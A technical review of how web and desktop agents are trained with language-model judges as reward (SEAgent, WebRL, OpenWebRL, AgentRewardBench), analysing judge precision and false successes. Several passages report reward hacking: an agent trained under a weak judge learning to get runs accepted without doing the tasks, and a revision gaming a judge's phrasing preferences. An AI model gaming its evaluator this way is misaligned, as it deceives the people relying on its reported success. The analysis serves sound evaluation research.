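Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make a judge they call the World State Model. They started with runs from 43 of OSWorld's Chrome tasks. GPT-4o described the screens and judged each run, and they kept the 860 runs on which its verdict matched OSWorld's hand-written checkers. They added 1,000 pairs of screenshots from before and after an action, with GPT-4o's descriptions of what had changed. The judge's training data therefore relied partly on checkers, although the agent's practice tasks have none.

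The training also improved the judge's precision on other software. On runs in office and professional applications, precision rose from 23.5% before fine-tuning to 69.3%, close to GPT-4o's 70.4%. Without the descriptions of changes, precision was 65.0%. Other projects have also trained small judges on a larger model's verdicts, using different methods.

For each run, the World State Model returns a verdict, the first redundant step and the first mistake. If a run fails and the first mistake is at step 8, steps 1 to 7 count as correct, step 8 counts as wrong, and the later steps get no label. If a run succeeds but has a redundant step, only the steps before the first redundant one count as correct.

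The agent then practices on the labeled steps. At a correct step, it proposes several actions for the same screen, and each one earns 1 point if it is the same type as the approved action and up to 1 more for similarity. A click, for example, scores higher the closer it lands to the approved click. GRPO compares these scores with one another. At a wrong step, a second term pushes the agent away from the action that caused the failure. The whole training loss is

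L = L(GRPO) + γ · L(failure)

where γ sets the weight of the failure term. On VS Code tasks, the agent reached 34.8% with γ at 0 and 37.7% with γ at 0.2, but only 23.1% with γ at 0.8. Learning from mistakes therefore helps a little in small doses and does harm in large ones. SEAgent calls the rewards for correct steps verifiable, but what they verify is similarity to an action that the judge approved. If the label is wrong, the agent gets full credit for repeating the mistake.

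SEAgent's proposer, Qwen2.5-72B, adjusts its tasks as the agent learns. It keeps a written guidebook to the software and updates it using the judge's verdicts and screen descriptions. For example, after the agent draws a rectangle in a presentation program and a panel with color and transparency settings appears, the proposer can ask for a green rectangle with 50% transparency. A failed attempt that the judge marks as a success could mislead the proposer as well as the agent, because it would suggest that the agent is ready for harder tasks.

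Sun and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of five OSWorld applications, and average success rose from 11.3% to 32.2%. They then fine-tuned a single agent on 3,500 successful runs from these specialists and trained it further across all five applications, where it reached 34.5%. A single agent trained on all five from the start reached 30.6%.

SEAgent also tests its training loop with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge. The agent's success rate on VS Code fell from 13.0% to 11.6%, whereas it reached 34.8% with the World State Model as judge. Neither run used the failure term. The percentages imply only 23 VS Code tasks, so the drop means little, but the gap between the two judges' results is about five tasks. PAE did well with a weak judge, probably because that judge only had to assess an outcome from three screenshots, while SEAgent's has to find the first mistake in a whole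 run.

### From a few sites to thousands

By 2026, developers were using the same kind of reward on a much larger collection of websites. *WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Apple that trains agents on offline copies of real sites and on invented sites. To make the copies, the system records a site's network traffic and replays it later, so that the site no longer changes or blocks the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each invented site and at least ten tasks for it. The training set has 2,560 invented sites with 44,227 tasks, plus 15,600 tasks on recorded sites.

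GPT-4o judges the runs from the instruction, the actions and the screenshots. Kar and colleagues first had Qwen3-VL-32B make one or more attempts at tasks from an existing collection generated by a language model, and kept the 51,700 runs that the judge accepted. They fine-tuned smaller agents on these runs, then trained the agents by reinforcement learning on 20,000 Weblica tasks, with the same judge's verdicts as the reward.

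The 8-billion-parameter agent improved from 28.6% to 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live sites, and from 24.8% to 35.6% on average over three such benchmarks. A judge model chosen for each benchmark scored the results, which is better than reusing the training judge but still isn't a programmatic check. Kar and colleagues chose the skills for their invented sites by analyzing another agent's attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, so part of the gain on that benchmark may come from practicing the skills it tests. The agent also improved by about 10 points on DeepShop, a shopping benchmark, and by nearly 12 on WebTailBench, which covers less common tasks.

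The judge agreed with people on 88% of runs in a validation test, but that figure doesn't show how many of the 51,700 accepted runs were failures. If 1% were, the agents would have 517 failed runs to imitate.

### When the task is impossible or unclear

A model that invents tasks for a site it hasn't seen will sometimes propose things the site doesn't support. Given only the name OpenStreetMap, PAE's proposer generated a task to find the nearest cinema to an address in Chicago and its current showtimes, which the map doesn't list. Zhou and colleagues inspected the tasks proposed from names alone and found that many were too hard or impossible. With screenshots, the proposer wrote more realistic tasks, and the agent's success rate on the map tests rose from 19.5% to 21.7%.

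The judge can't mark a task as bad. Under PAE's prompt, it has to reject a run that finds the cinema and reports that showtimes aren't available, because the agent hasn't done exactly what the task required. An agent can therefore earn a reward on this task only if the judge makes a mistake, such as accepting made-up showtimes. PAE's judge is supposed to check every claim against the screenshots. Overall, the share of the 7-billion-parameter agent's errors that involved made-up information did fall, from 37% to 23%.

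If the judge rejects every attempt at an impossible task, the task wastes computing time but does no other harm, because both PAE and ZeroGUI discard the runs. In ZeroGUI, a single false success keeps the task in training, and in a group of 64 attempts, the falsely accepted one gets an advantage of about 7.9. The filter therefore keeps only the impossible tasks on which the judge makes a mistake. If the judge accepted 1% of failed attempts and its errors were independent, about 47% of impossible tasks would stay in training.

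ZeroGUI includes infeasible tasks in training, some of which GPT-4o writes deliberately, and the agent is supposed to answer "FAIL". The judge doesn't see the agent's text, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how such an answer earns a reward. Training on these tasks appears to help. On the three test applications, the agent handled 41.3% of infeasible tasks correctly, compared with 22.1% when its training included none.

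Training still made the agent worse at recognizing infeasible tasks. OSWorld has 30 such tasks, and ZeroGUI reports success rates both with and without them. Based on these rates, the agent recognized about 90% of the infeasible tasks before training, 58% after the first stage and 70% at the end. Its success on feasible tasks rose from 11.3% to 15.8% over the same period. Yang and colleagues suggest that false successes may have made the agent overconfident, and that the judge may lack the software knowledge to tell which tasks are impossible.

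Rewarding an agent for giving up is also risky. Zhou and colleagues found that about half of the fine-tuned LLaVA-7B agent's apparent successes on WebArena's original forum and shop tasks were guesses of "no" or "N/A" on tasks that happened to be impossible. WebArena's checkers accepted these guesses, so programmatic rewards carry this risk too.

Unclear tasks cause a different problem, because the judge has to decide what the task means. One of ZeroGUI's generated tasks is to look up a lecture and play the video "if it's available". If the agent finds no video, it may have finished the task or given up too early. The judge could reasonably decide either way, and might decide differently for two identical attempts. GRPO would then reward one and penalize the other. Unanimous voting makes this less likely, but it also rejects attempts that a person might well accept.

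Weblica checks tasks on its recorded sites before training and keeps only those an agent has completed there. This should remove most impossible tasks, if the agent really did complete the tasks it is credited with. It also removes tasks that are possible but too hard for that agent, which may be some of the most useful to practice.

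## Small models trained to judge: WebRL and OpenWebRL

Most of the judges described so far are general-purpose models working from a written prompt, and many are proprietary. Their owners charge for each verdict and can change or withdraw a model mid-project. A small open-weight model avoids both problems, but without special training it tends to judge badly, as SEAgent's experiments on VS Code suggest. WebRL and OpenWebRL each use a trained judge with 8 billion parameters. WebRL's judge learned from labels produced by programmatic checkers, while OpenWebRL's learned to reproduce the verdicts of GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI.

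### A judge that learned from checkers

In *WEBRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on WebArena's self-hosted sites. The agents read each page's HTML instead of a screenshot. WebArena-Lite, a human-verified version of the benchmark, supplied 1,186 training tasks, each with a demonstration and a checker. The researchers also wanted the agent to practice on thousands of newly generated tasks, which had no checkers, so they needed a judge.

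To train its judge, WebRL reworded the existing instructions, changed details such as place and product names, and adjusted the checkers to match. Several agents then attempted these tasks, and the checkers labeled each run as a success or a failure. These runs and the original demonstrations gave 12,200 examples. No larger model supplied verdicts. However, WebArena's checkers use GPT-4 to compare some answers with a reference, so a language model may have influenced a few labels.

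The judge receives the instruction, the list of actions and the HTML of the final page. It doesn't receive earlier pages because they would take up too much of its limited input. The agent can add notes to its actions that quote useful information from a page. If it found an answer halfway through the run, the agent's own note may be the only evidence the judge has.

The judge has to answer YES or NO. Like any language model, it gives each possible next word a probability, and the reward comes from comparing two of them:

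R = 1 if P(YES) > P(NO), otherwise 0

A run with a YES probability of 0.51 therefore gets the same reward as one with 0.99. A stricter rule, such as accepting only runs above 0.8, should raise precision but lower recall somewhat. Qi and colleagues don't report trying this.

WebRL compared its judge with GPT-4-Turbo, which received the same input, and with two of Pan and colleagues' designs. Checkers labeled the runs on WebArena-Lite's test tasks, and people labeled a separate sample of 100 runs.

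| Judge | Agreement with checkers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| WebRL's 8B judge | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| Captioner + GPT-4-Turbo | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4V | 71.2% | 70.5% |

The small judge scores 6 to 10 points higher than much larger models. It does nearly as well when measured against human labels, so it probably hasn't just learned the quirks of the checkers. But it was trained on the same websites it was tested on, so these results don't show how well it would do on others.

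The paper reports only accuracy for the judge, so we don't know what share of the runs it accepts are actually failures. Suppose the judge is wrong about 20% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. When the agent succeeds on 21% of tasks, roughly its rate at the start of reinforcement learning, about half of the accepted runs would be failures. At a success rate of 42%, about a quarter would be.

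### Turning failed tasks into new ones

The agent first learns to imitate the demonstrations. It then trains in eight phases, each with 500 new tasks. GPT-4o writes these tasks, using ones the agent has failed as examples. It is prompted to reuse the place, user and product names from the examples where possible, so that it doesn't invent things the site lacks.

Two filters remove unsuitable tasks. A critic that estimates the agent's chance of success, as DigiRL's value functions do, scores each task from its starting page. Only tasks that score between 0.05 and 0.75 remain. GPT-4o then removes tasks that the site can't support, using rules that Qi and colleagues wrote after reviewing generated tasks by hand.

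Some of the new tasks are easier or clearer versions of the old ones. For example, one task asked for a figure from a shop's best-seller report, and a new version in the next phase specified the report's "yearly interval". The agent could complete the clearer version, which helped it with the original. Other new tasks add requirements and are harder.

The judge's verdicts also determine which tasks the agent gets next. If the judge wrongly rejects a success, GPT-4o writes more tasks of a kind the agent can already do, which wastes some training. Wrongly accepting a failure does more harm, because the failed task isn't added to the examples GPT-4o uses to write new tasks, and WebRL stores the failed run for further training. As in DigiRL, wrong verdicts also distort the critic's estimates.

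### Keeping the agent close to its earlier self

An agent that trains on new tasks in every phase can forget how to do the old ones. WebRL limits this by comparing the agent with a copy from the end of the previous phase. For each action, it minimizes

L = (β · log(π / π₀) − A)²

where π is the probability the current agent gives the action, π₀ is the probability the earlier copy gave it, A is the action's advantage, and β controls how far the two may differ. The loss is zero when π = π₀ · exp(A/β). If β is 1, an action with an advantage of 0.4 should become about 1.5 times as probable as before. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 55, so there is very little restraint. In single-phase tests, the agent did badly with β at 0.01 because it overfitted to the current tasks.

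Unlike the advantage-weighted imitation that DigiRL builds on, WebRL can make a bad action less probable. Leaving out a discount for distance from the end of the run, the advantage of any action before the last is

A = 0.5 · (V′ − V) + 0.5 · (R − V)

where V and V′ are the critic's estimates before and after the action, and R is the judge's final verdict. Suppose an action raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6. Its advantage is 0.4 if the judge accepts the run and −0.1 if the judge rejects it. A wrong verdict can therefore turn encouragement into discouragement for the same click, or the reverse.

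WebRL also mixes in old runs, but only successful ones. From these it keeps actions whose typical per-token probability under the current agent is between 0.5 and 0.95, which excludes actions the agent is already very likely to take and those it is very unlikely to take. In a single-phase test, the agent reached 31.5% with this filter and 29.1% when it reused everything. Performance got worse over the phases when the stored runs were removed. Without new tasks, the agent still improved, but more slowly, and it ended only slightly ahead of one trained with DigiRL's method.

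### Results that the judge did not score

WebArena-Lite's checkers scored all the agents on 165 test tasks, so WebRL's results don't depend on the judge that trained the agents.

| Agent | Before training | After imitation | After WebRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama agent reached 30.3% with DigiRL's method and 23.0% with filtered cloning. GPT-4-Turbo, with a simple prompt and no training, solved 17.6%. The exact size of WebRL's gain is somewhat uncertain, because a later paper from Google DeepMind, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), puts its score at 38.4%. During training, Wang and colleagues used WebRL's judge to decide whether their own agent, Gemma3-12B, had reached its final goal.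 They also gave rewards for intermediate goals, and the agent improved from 6.4% to 43.0%.

In *WEBAGENT-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model without a judge, using only rewards from checkers on WebArena's 647 remaining tasks. They used a version of GRPO, and the model reached 44.8%, about four test tasks more than WebRL. The algorithms differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of rewards, but 4,000 generated tasks with an imperfect judge gave no better result than a much smaller set with checkers. Where enough tasks already have checkers, training a judge may not be worth the effort.

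### OpenWebRL's training on live sites

Live websites offer no such set of checkers, so OpenWebRL, which trains agents on them, uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. Its tasks come from WebGym, a collection of 292,000 tasks. Removing tasks that overlapped with the test benchmarks, tasks on unstable sites and near-duplicates left 15,601 for collecting demonstrations.

The demonstrations came from Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open-weight model. The researchers selected 412 of its accepted runs, covering 70 websites, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, the small model that would become the agent, to imitate them. An agent trained on 1,900 runs selected less carefully started reinforcement learning from a fairly strong position, but it soon stopped improving and finished behind the agent trained on 412. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavier imitation training makes an agent harder to change later.

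A stricter filter for near-duplicates left about 2,200 tasks for reinforcement learning. In each of 90 rounds, the system gathered 48 groups of five runs, counting only groups whose rewards were not all the same, and updated the agent with GRPO. The agent had up to 15 steps per run in these rounds, then trained for another 50 rounds with up to 30 steps per run.

GPT-4.1 reads the actions, the final answer and three recent screenshots, and is prompted to trust the screenshots over anything that conflicts with them. In one example, the agent had to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. It searched a health site for "dentist", applied the five-star filter and reported one 0.2 miles away. But it had never entered the zip code, and the judge rejected the run because the screenshots showed results for Quincy, a town in Washington State.

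The reward combines the verdict with a check on the agent's format. The agent has to close its reasoning properly and produce an action that the browser software can read. The reward is

R = −1 if the run ends because of repeated format errors

R = 0 if the run fails the format check in another way

R = J otherwise

where J is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, and is always 0 for an unfinished run. A malformed run therefore can't earn a reward by looking successful, but among well-formed runs that end with an answer, the reward is only as good as the judge.

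Filtered cloning, which accounted for most of DigiRL's improvement, failed in this setting. An agent that started from the same 412 demonstrations and imitated only its accepted runs earned competitive training rewards at first, but its test success fell steadily to below 30%, while the GRPO agent's rose to more than 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation isn't enough, although the cloning agent also lacked the rule that discards groups with identical rewards.

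### What the verdicts cost

A typical training run calls GPT-4.1 as the judge 43,200 times, at a cost of about $545.50, or roughly 1.3 cents per verdict. Yang and colleagues also report collecting about 54,000 agent runs during training. If the two figures describe the same experiment, about four in five of those runs reached the judge.

This cost is modest compared with the roughly 300 hours on high-end graphics processors that the same training takes, but it recurs with every experiment. Ten training runs to compare different settings would cost about $5,500 for verdicts alone. Reproducing the work also requires access to the same proprietary model.

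To remove this cost, Yang and colleagues distilled GPT-4.1's judgments into an 8-billion-parameter model. They collected 12,500 varied runs from online training, with GPT-4.1's reasoning and verdict for each, and trained the small judge to produce both. At 1.3 cents each, those labels would cost about $160, less than a third of the price of judging one full training run. The saving of $545.50 per experiment covers only API charges, since the small judge still needs processors to run on.

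WebRL's judge outputs only YES or NO, while OpenWebRL's writes out its reasoning first. That makes each verdict slower, but a person can read why the judge rejected a run. Yang and colleagues don't report a version trained on verdicts alone, so it's unclear whether the reasoning also makes the judge more accurate.

### Agreement with GPT-4.1 and with people

The distilled judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new runs from different stages of training and had an F1 score of 92.1%. It did better overall than GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-32B and WebJudge-7B, another small judge trained for web tasks.

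These figures are calculated as if GPT-4.1 were always correct, on a sample in which it accepted most of the runs. An accuracy of 89.8% means the two judges disagreed on 51 runs, and the F1 score implies that they both accepted about 297 and both rejected about 152. A judge that accepted every run would have had an F1 score of at least 74%. If the disagreements split evenly between the two directions, the distilled judge accepted about 14% of the runs that GPT-4.1 rejected.

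For a comparison with people, Yang and colleagues used AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with verdicts from human experts.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebRL's 8B judge | 72.8% | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| OpenWebRL's 4B judge | 73.2% | 67.0% | 70.0% |
| WebJudge-7B | 75.7% | 58.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 68.1% | 80.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 69.4% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

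More than a quarter of the runs that the 8B judge accepted were failures according to the experts. GPT-4o has higher recall and F1 than the 8B judge in the paper's own table, although the paper credits the 8B judge with the best overall figures for both. The 8B judge has the highest recall and F1 among the small trained judges, and its precision is somewhat higher than GPT-4o's.

Yang and colleagues see these results as a lower bound. The runs came from agents with different sets of actions, some of which had only approximate equivalents in OpenWebRL, and they lacked the browser feedback that the judge had learned to use. Yang and colleagues may well be right that the judge is more accurate on OpenWebRL's own runs, but the 500-run test can't establish that, because no person labeled those runs. The paper also doesn't report GPT-4.1's score on AgentRewardBench, which would help separate the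 teacher's errors from those that distillation added.

### Agents trained under each judge

Replacing GPT-4.1 with its small copy barely changed the agent's average score. The table also lists the model that scored each benchmark.

| Agent | WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | Online-Mind2Web (o4-mini) | DeepShop (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| After the 412 demonstrations | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
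| Then trained with GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| Then trained with the distilled judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% |

The two trained agents average 68.4% and 68.3%, but they differ more on individual benchmarks. The agent trained with the distilled judge scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager, or about 31 of 595 tasks, and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop, or only seven of 150. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to know whether either difference would recur.

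The copy clearly beats an untrained judge of the same size. When Yang and colleagues used a prompted Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the agent's training reward rose higher than with the other judges, but its test success fell well below that of agents trained with them. The agent had learned to get its runs accepted without doing the tasks. PAE had improved its agents with an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge, but it trains them to imitate accepted runs, which may give them fewer opportunities to exploit a weak judge than dozens of rounds of GRPO do.

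### Language models on both sides of the test

The scores of 67.0% and 64.0% are based on judgments by o4-mini and GPT-4o, not by people or by programs that check a site's state. DeepShop uses code to combine GPT-4o's structured answers into a result, but GPT-4o makes the judgments. The training reward came from a different model, GPT-4.1, but all three are OpenAI models and may overlook some of the same things. An agent that learned to produce failures that GPT-4.1 accepts as successes could therefore also score too high on the tests.

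*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar problem outside web tasks, in a system that repeatedly revised an agent for finding defects. One revision raised the judge's score by using phrasing that the judge scored highly, while the agent's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The judge also agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set its developers used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

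Suppose, for a rough estimate, that OpenWebRL's agent really completed 45% of Online-Mind2Web tasks both before and after reinforcement learning, and that o4-mini recognized 90% of real successes each time. To produce the reported rise from 47.0% to 67.0%, o4-mini would have to go from accepting about 12% of failed runs to accepting about 48%. That seems unlikely, so much of the gain is probably real. But a smaller increase in false successes could easily account for the 3.3-point lead over Qwen3-VL-235B, the much larger model that supplied the demonstrations.

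Some of the evidence behind OpenWebRL's design comes from a test judge more closely connected to the training judge. Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 as the test judge for the success curves that compare training methods. These curves include the test of the distilled judge, so GPT-4.1 was scoring agents trained with a judge distilled from it. This method can still reveal some failures. For example, when the agent reused each batch of runs three times, its training reward stayed high while its success rate on the test tasks, as judged by GPT-4.1, fell. But if both judges reward the same mistake, the two curves will rise together.

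Yang and colleagues also inspected 100 failed runs by hand. They attributed 51% of them to problems with access to live sites, such as CAPTCHAs and pages that didn't load, and 9% to unclear tasks or evaluation errors. The 9% included a few completed tasks that the judge had marked as incomplete. Inspecting rejected runs can reveal only this kind of judging error. To count false successes, people would have to check accepted runs.

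### What a copy inherits

A distilled judge can outperform its teacher only by accident or by smoothing out some of the teacher's inconsistencies. If GPT-4.1 wrongly accepts one run and correctly rejects a similar one, the small judge has no reliable pattern to learn from, and over many examples it may learn the more common verdict. But if GPT-4.1 regularly fails to detect a missing filter on shopping pages, its labels train the small judge to make the same error, and adding more of them would reinforce it.

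High agreement with the teacher also leaves a wide range of possible accuracy. Suppose GPT-4.1 were wrong on 10% of runs, and its copy disagreed with it on 10.2%. If the disagreements corrected all of GPT-4.1's errors, the copy would be wrong on only 0.2% of runs. If they all fell on runs that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly, the copy would be wrong on 20.2%. If the copy disagreed equally often whether GPT-4.1 was right or wrong, it would be wrong on about 18%.

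Labels from checkers avoid the teacher's mistakes because they don't depend on another model's judgment of the run. If an agent fills in an order form but never places the order, a checker that queries the shop's database labels the run a failure. After enough such examples, a judge may learn that a completed form isn't enough and that a real order usually produces a confirmation message. The judge still can't detect a failure that leaves no trace in its input, and it can learn a checker's errors, just as a judge trained on a teacher's labels learns the teacher's errors.

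The greater limitation is that WebRL's labels cover only tasks on WebArena's sites, whereas GPT-4.1 can label a run on almost any website. SEAgent combined the two sources by training its judge only on GPT-4o verdicts that matched OSWorld's checkers. This removes known errors but still requires checkers. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) offers a way to get more checkers. It describes copies of websites with generated tasks, along with programs that query each copy's database to decide whether the agent succeeded. The system trains agents directly on these results, but they could also be used to train a judge. That judge would have to work on the real sites, where pages change and fail in ways the copies may not reproduce.

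## Judges and programs against human experts: AgentRewardBench

WebRL used programmatic checkers to label its judge's training data, and several of the accuracy figures above also treat the checkers as correct. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested both the checkers and 12 judges against the labels that web-agent researchers gave after reviewing the runs. The checkers were wrong about as often as the best judge, but they mostly made the opposite kind of error.

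### Runs, labels and judges

The collection contains 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images; AssistantBench, whose tasks use live websites; and WorkArena and WorkArena++, which use the business software ServiceNow. The agents were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 wasn't run on VisualWebArena because it can't read images. Lù and colleagues set aside 196 runs for development and tested the judges on the other 1,106.

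Six experts reviewed the runs' screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and could open the site when the screenshots weren't enough. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each run. Did the agent achieve the goal? Did it take unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as buying products the user hadn't asked for? Did it get stuck in a loop, such as repeatedly clicking a disabled button?

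The judges follow three designs. The first is Pan and colleagues' design, using GPT-4o. The second, NNetNav, has Llama 3.3 read a summary of how the page changed during the run and give a rating from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success. The third, a simplified design by Lù and colleagues, gives one model the instruction, the actions, the agent's reasoning and the final page, and has it answer all the questions in one reply. Precision is the main measure because filtered cloning trains on every run the judge accepts.

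| Judge | View of the pages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic checkers | varies by task | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% |
| Pan and colleagues' design | description of final page | 67.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| Pan and colleagues' design | final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 69.5% |
| NNetNav | summary of changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simplified | final accessibility tree | 68.8% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
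| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simplified | final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o, simplified | final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o, simplified | final screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, simplified | final accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, simplified | final screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.3, simplified | final accessibility tree | 67.7% | 79.0% | 72.9% |
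| Qwen2.5-VL, simplified | final accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, simplified | final screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% | 73.7% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each judge accepted were failures. In one such run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

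Precision also varied a lot between benchmarks. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree reached 94.6% on WorkArena but only 63.0% on WorkArena++, which has longer tasks on the same software. Some of that difference comes from the agents' success rates, which were about 58% on WorkArena and 15% on WorkArena++.

Showing GPT-4o mini a screenshot of the final page raised its precision only slightly, from 60.7% to 64.5%, so it must have based most of its verdicts on the list of actions and the agent's own reasoning. Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot lowered precision to 62.1%.

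The judges detected loops fairly well but side effects very poorly. The experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree caught 66 of these, but it flagged roughly 860 runs in total, which makes its warning nearly useless as a training penalty.

### Correct runs that a program rejects

The published rates can be converted back into counts. The experts marked 295 of the 1,106 test runs as successful.

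| | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic checkers | 165 | 130 | 32 | 162 |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 245 | 50 | 106 | 156 |

The checkers accepted less than a third as many failed runs as the judge did, but they rejected 130 runs that the experts considered successful. One WebArena task is to answer the question "What's the closest national park to the largest city in Maine?" The agent correctly answered, in a full sentence, that the closest national park to Portland, the state's largest city, is Acadia National Park. The checker rejected this answer because it requires the whole reply to match "Acadia National Park" exactly.

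With GRPO, a mistake like this wastes a good run and also penalizes the correct answer. Suppose one run in a group of five answers with the bare name, another answers with the full sentence, and three fail. The bare name gets an advantage of 2, and the correct sentence gets −0.5, the same as the failures. Training would then teach the agent to be brief, which is harmless here but unrelated to finding parks. Across the test runs, 14% of those the checkers rejected were successes, compared with 7% of those the GPT-4o judge rejected.

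Rejecting correct runs also distorts comparisons between agents. These are the success rates on WebArena according to each source:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, while the checkers and the judge both scored Qwen2.5-VL higher. Lù and colleagues point out the error in the checkers' ranking, but their own judge's ranking has the same error.

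A later audit found the same kind of error in a cleaner set of tasks. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 human-verified tasks of WebArena-Lite, with and without written guidance and with limits of 15 and 25 steps. Reviewers then examined every run the checkers had rejected. They changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements, giving the most weight to the state of the site and the least to the agent's notes.

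| Setting | Accepted by checkers | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 |

The reviewers found 47 successes that the checkers had marked as failures, between 9 and 14 in each setting. Some were correct answers in the wrong format, and others were changes to the site that the final check missed. Without guidance, the agent passed the checkers on six fewer tasks when allowed 25 steps instead of 15. After review, the difference was only one task.

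Gan and colleagues reviewed only rejected runs, so their corrections could only raise the scores. On AgentRewardBench, 21% of the WebArena runs that the checkers accepted were failures. If that rate applied here, about 11 of the 51 runs accepted in the last setting would be false successes, nearly offsetting the 12 successes recovered from rejected runs. The true rate is probably lower because people had already corrected WebArena-Lite's tasks, but only a review of the accepted runs could confirm this.

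### Agreement with the benchmark and agreement with people

Papers often report a judge's accuracy as its agreement with a benchmark's checking programs. This measures how well the judge can replace those programs, which is useful for predicting benchmark scores. Agreement with people measures how well the judge identifies finished tasks.

A judge's scores against the experts and against the checkers can differ a lot. A judge that gave exactly the experts' verdict on all 1,106 test runs would have a precision of only 55.9% against the checkers, because they accept 165 of the 295 runs it accepts. Its recall would be 83.8%. The checkers have the reverse scores against the experts, with 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall. The judge that matched the experts would agree with the checkers on 85% of runs, while one that rejected everything would agree on 82%.

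This affects Pan and colleagues' results on WebArena, where fewer than half of the runs their best judge accepted had passed the checkers. Some of the rest were probably real successes. Any other precision figure based on string-matching checks is probably too low for the same reason.

Every verdict is either success or failure, so whenever the experts, the checkers and the judge disagree, exactly one of them differs from the other two. The experts differ from both others when the checkers and the judge make the same mistake. For the GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree, this can happen on at most 50 successes and 32 failures, because for each kind of mistake, either the checkers or the judge made only that many. The limits for the checkers and the judge follow from their total errors.

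| Alone against the other two | Fewest runs | Most runs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 82 |
| Checkers | 80 | 162 |
| GPT-4o judge | 74 | 156 |

The experts, the checkers and the judge therefore all agree on between 788 and 870 runs, or 71% to 79%. If the checkers and the judge made their mistakes independently, they would both disagree with the experts on only about 26 runs. Disagreement between a checker and a judge would then be a good way to choose runs for a person to review, since it would reveal most of either one's errors. But some tasks are probably hard for both, so the real number of shared errors may well be higher.

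The experts also disagree with each other sometimes. A second expert labeled the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena and gave the same verdict on success 89.3% of the time. Across all four agents on that benchmark, the GPT-4o judge differed from the final labels on 19% of runs, and the checkers differed from them on 23%. The experts' 11% disagreement isn't negligible by comparison, so a judge that agreed with the labels 95% of the time would be matching one group's decisions about unclear tasks as well as recognizing success. Lù and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion, which gives each run one label but doesn't make the instruction clearer.

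### WebJudge and long runs

On live websites, human judgment is the only reference for whether an agent completed a task. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites that was later used to test OpenWebRL. When people scored the runs, agents did far worse than their published results on WebVoyager, and many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, which was released in early 2024. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so lenient scoring on WebVoyager can explain only part of the drop.

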